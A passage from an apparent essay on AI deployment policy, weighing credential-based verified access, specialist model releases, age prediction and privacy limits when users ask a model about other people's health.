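Specialist models make such arrangements easier. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists separate system cards for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind-6, so OpenAI can assess them separately from its general models. OpenAI also varies its treatment of accounts within a general model. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests that could have both harmless and harmful uses when they come from users it flags as potentially high-risk.

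Verification works best when the possible harm is severe, few people have a legitimate need, and their employers can vouch for them. Hazardous laboratory work fits this fairly well. But verification also gives access to the people who can do the most with an answer, including experts who lack only the last step. A credential is weak evidence of its holder's intentions, and someone else may gain control of the account. Independent researchers and people at small institutions may struggle to qualify even when their work is harmless.

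Verified access offers little to people with ordinary personal questions. Joan has no professional credentials, so requiring them would deny her the warning about her kidneys. Checking everyone's identity would also make people reveal more about themselves before asking about an embarrassing illness.

A developer can instead estimate who a user is, but then it must make individualized inferences of its own. OpenAI applies stricter rules on subjects including eating disorders and self-harm to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. Adults the system mistakes for teenagers get the stricter rules too.

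A user's credential does not settle whether a model should answer questions about other people. A verified pharmacist may have good reason to ask detailed questions about drug interactions, but her credential gives her no right to paste in a neighbour's posts and ask whether the neighbour has kidney disease.
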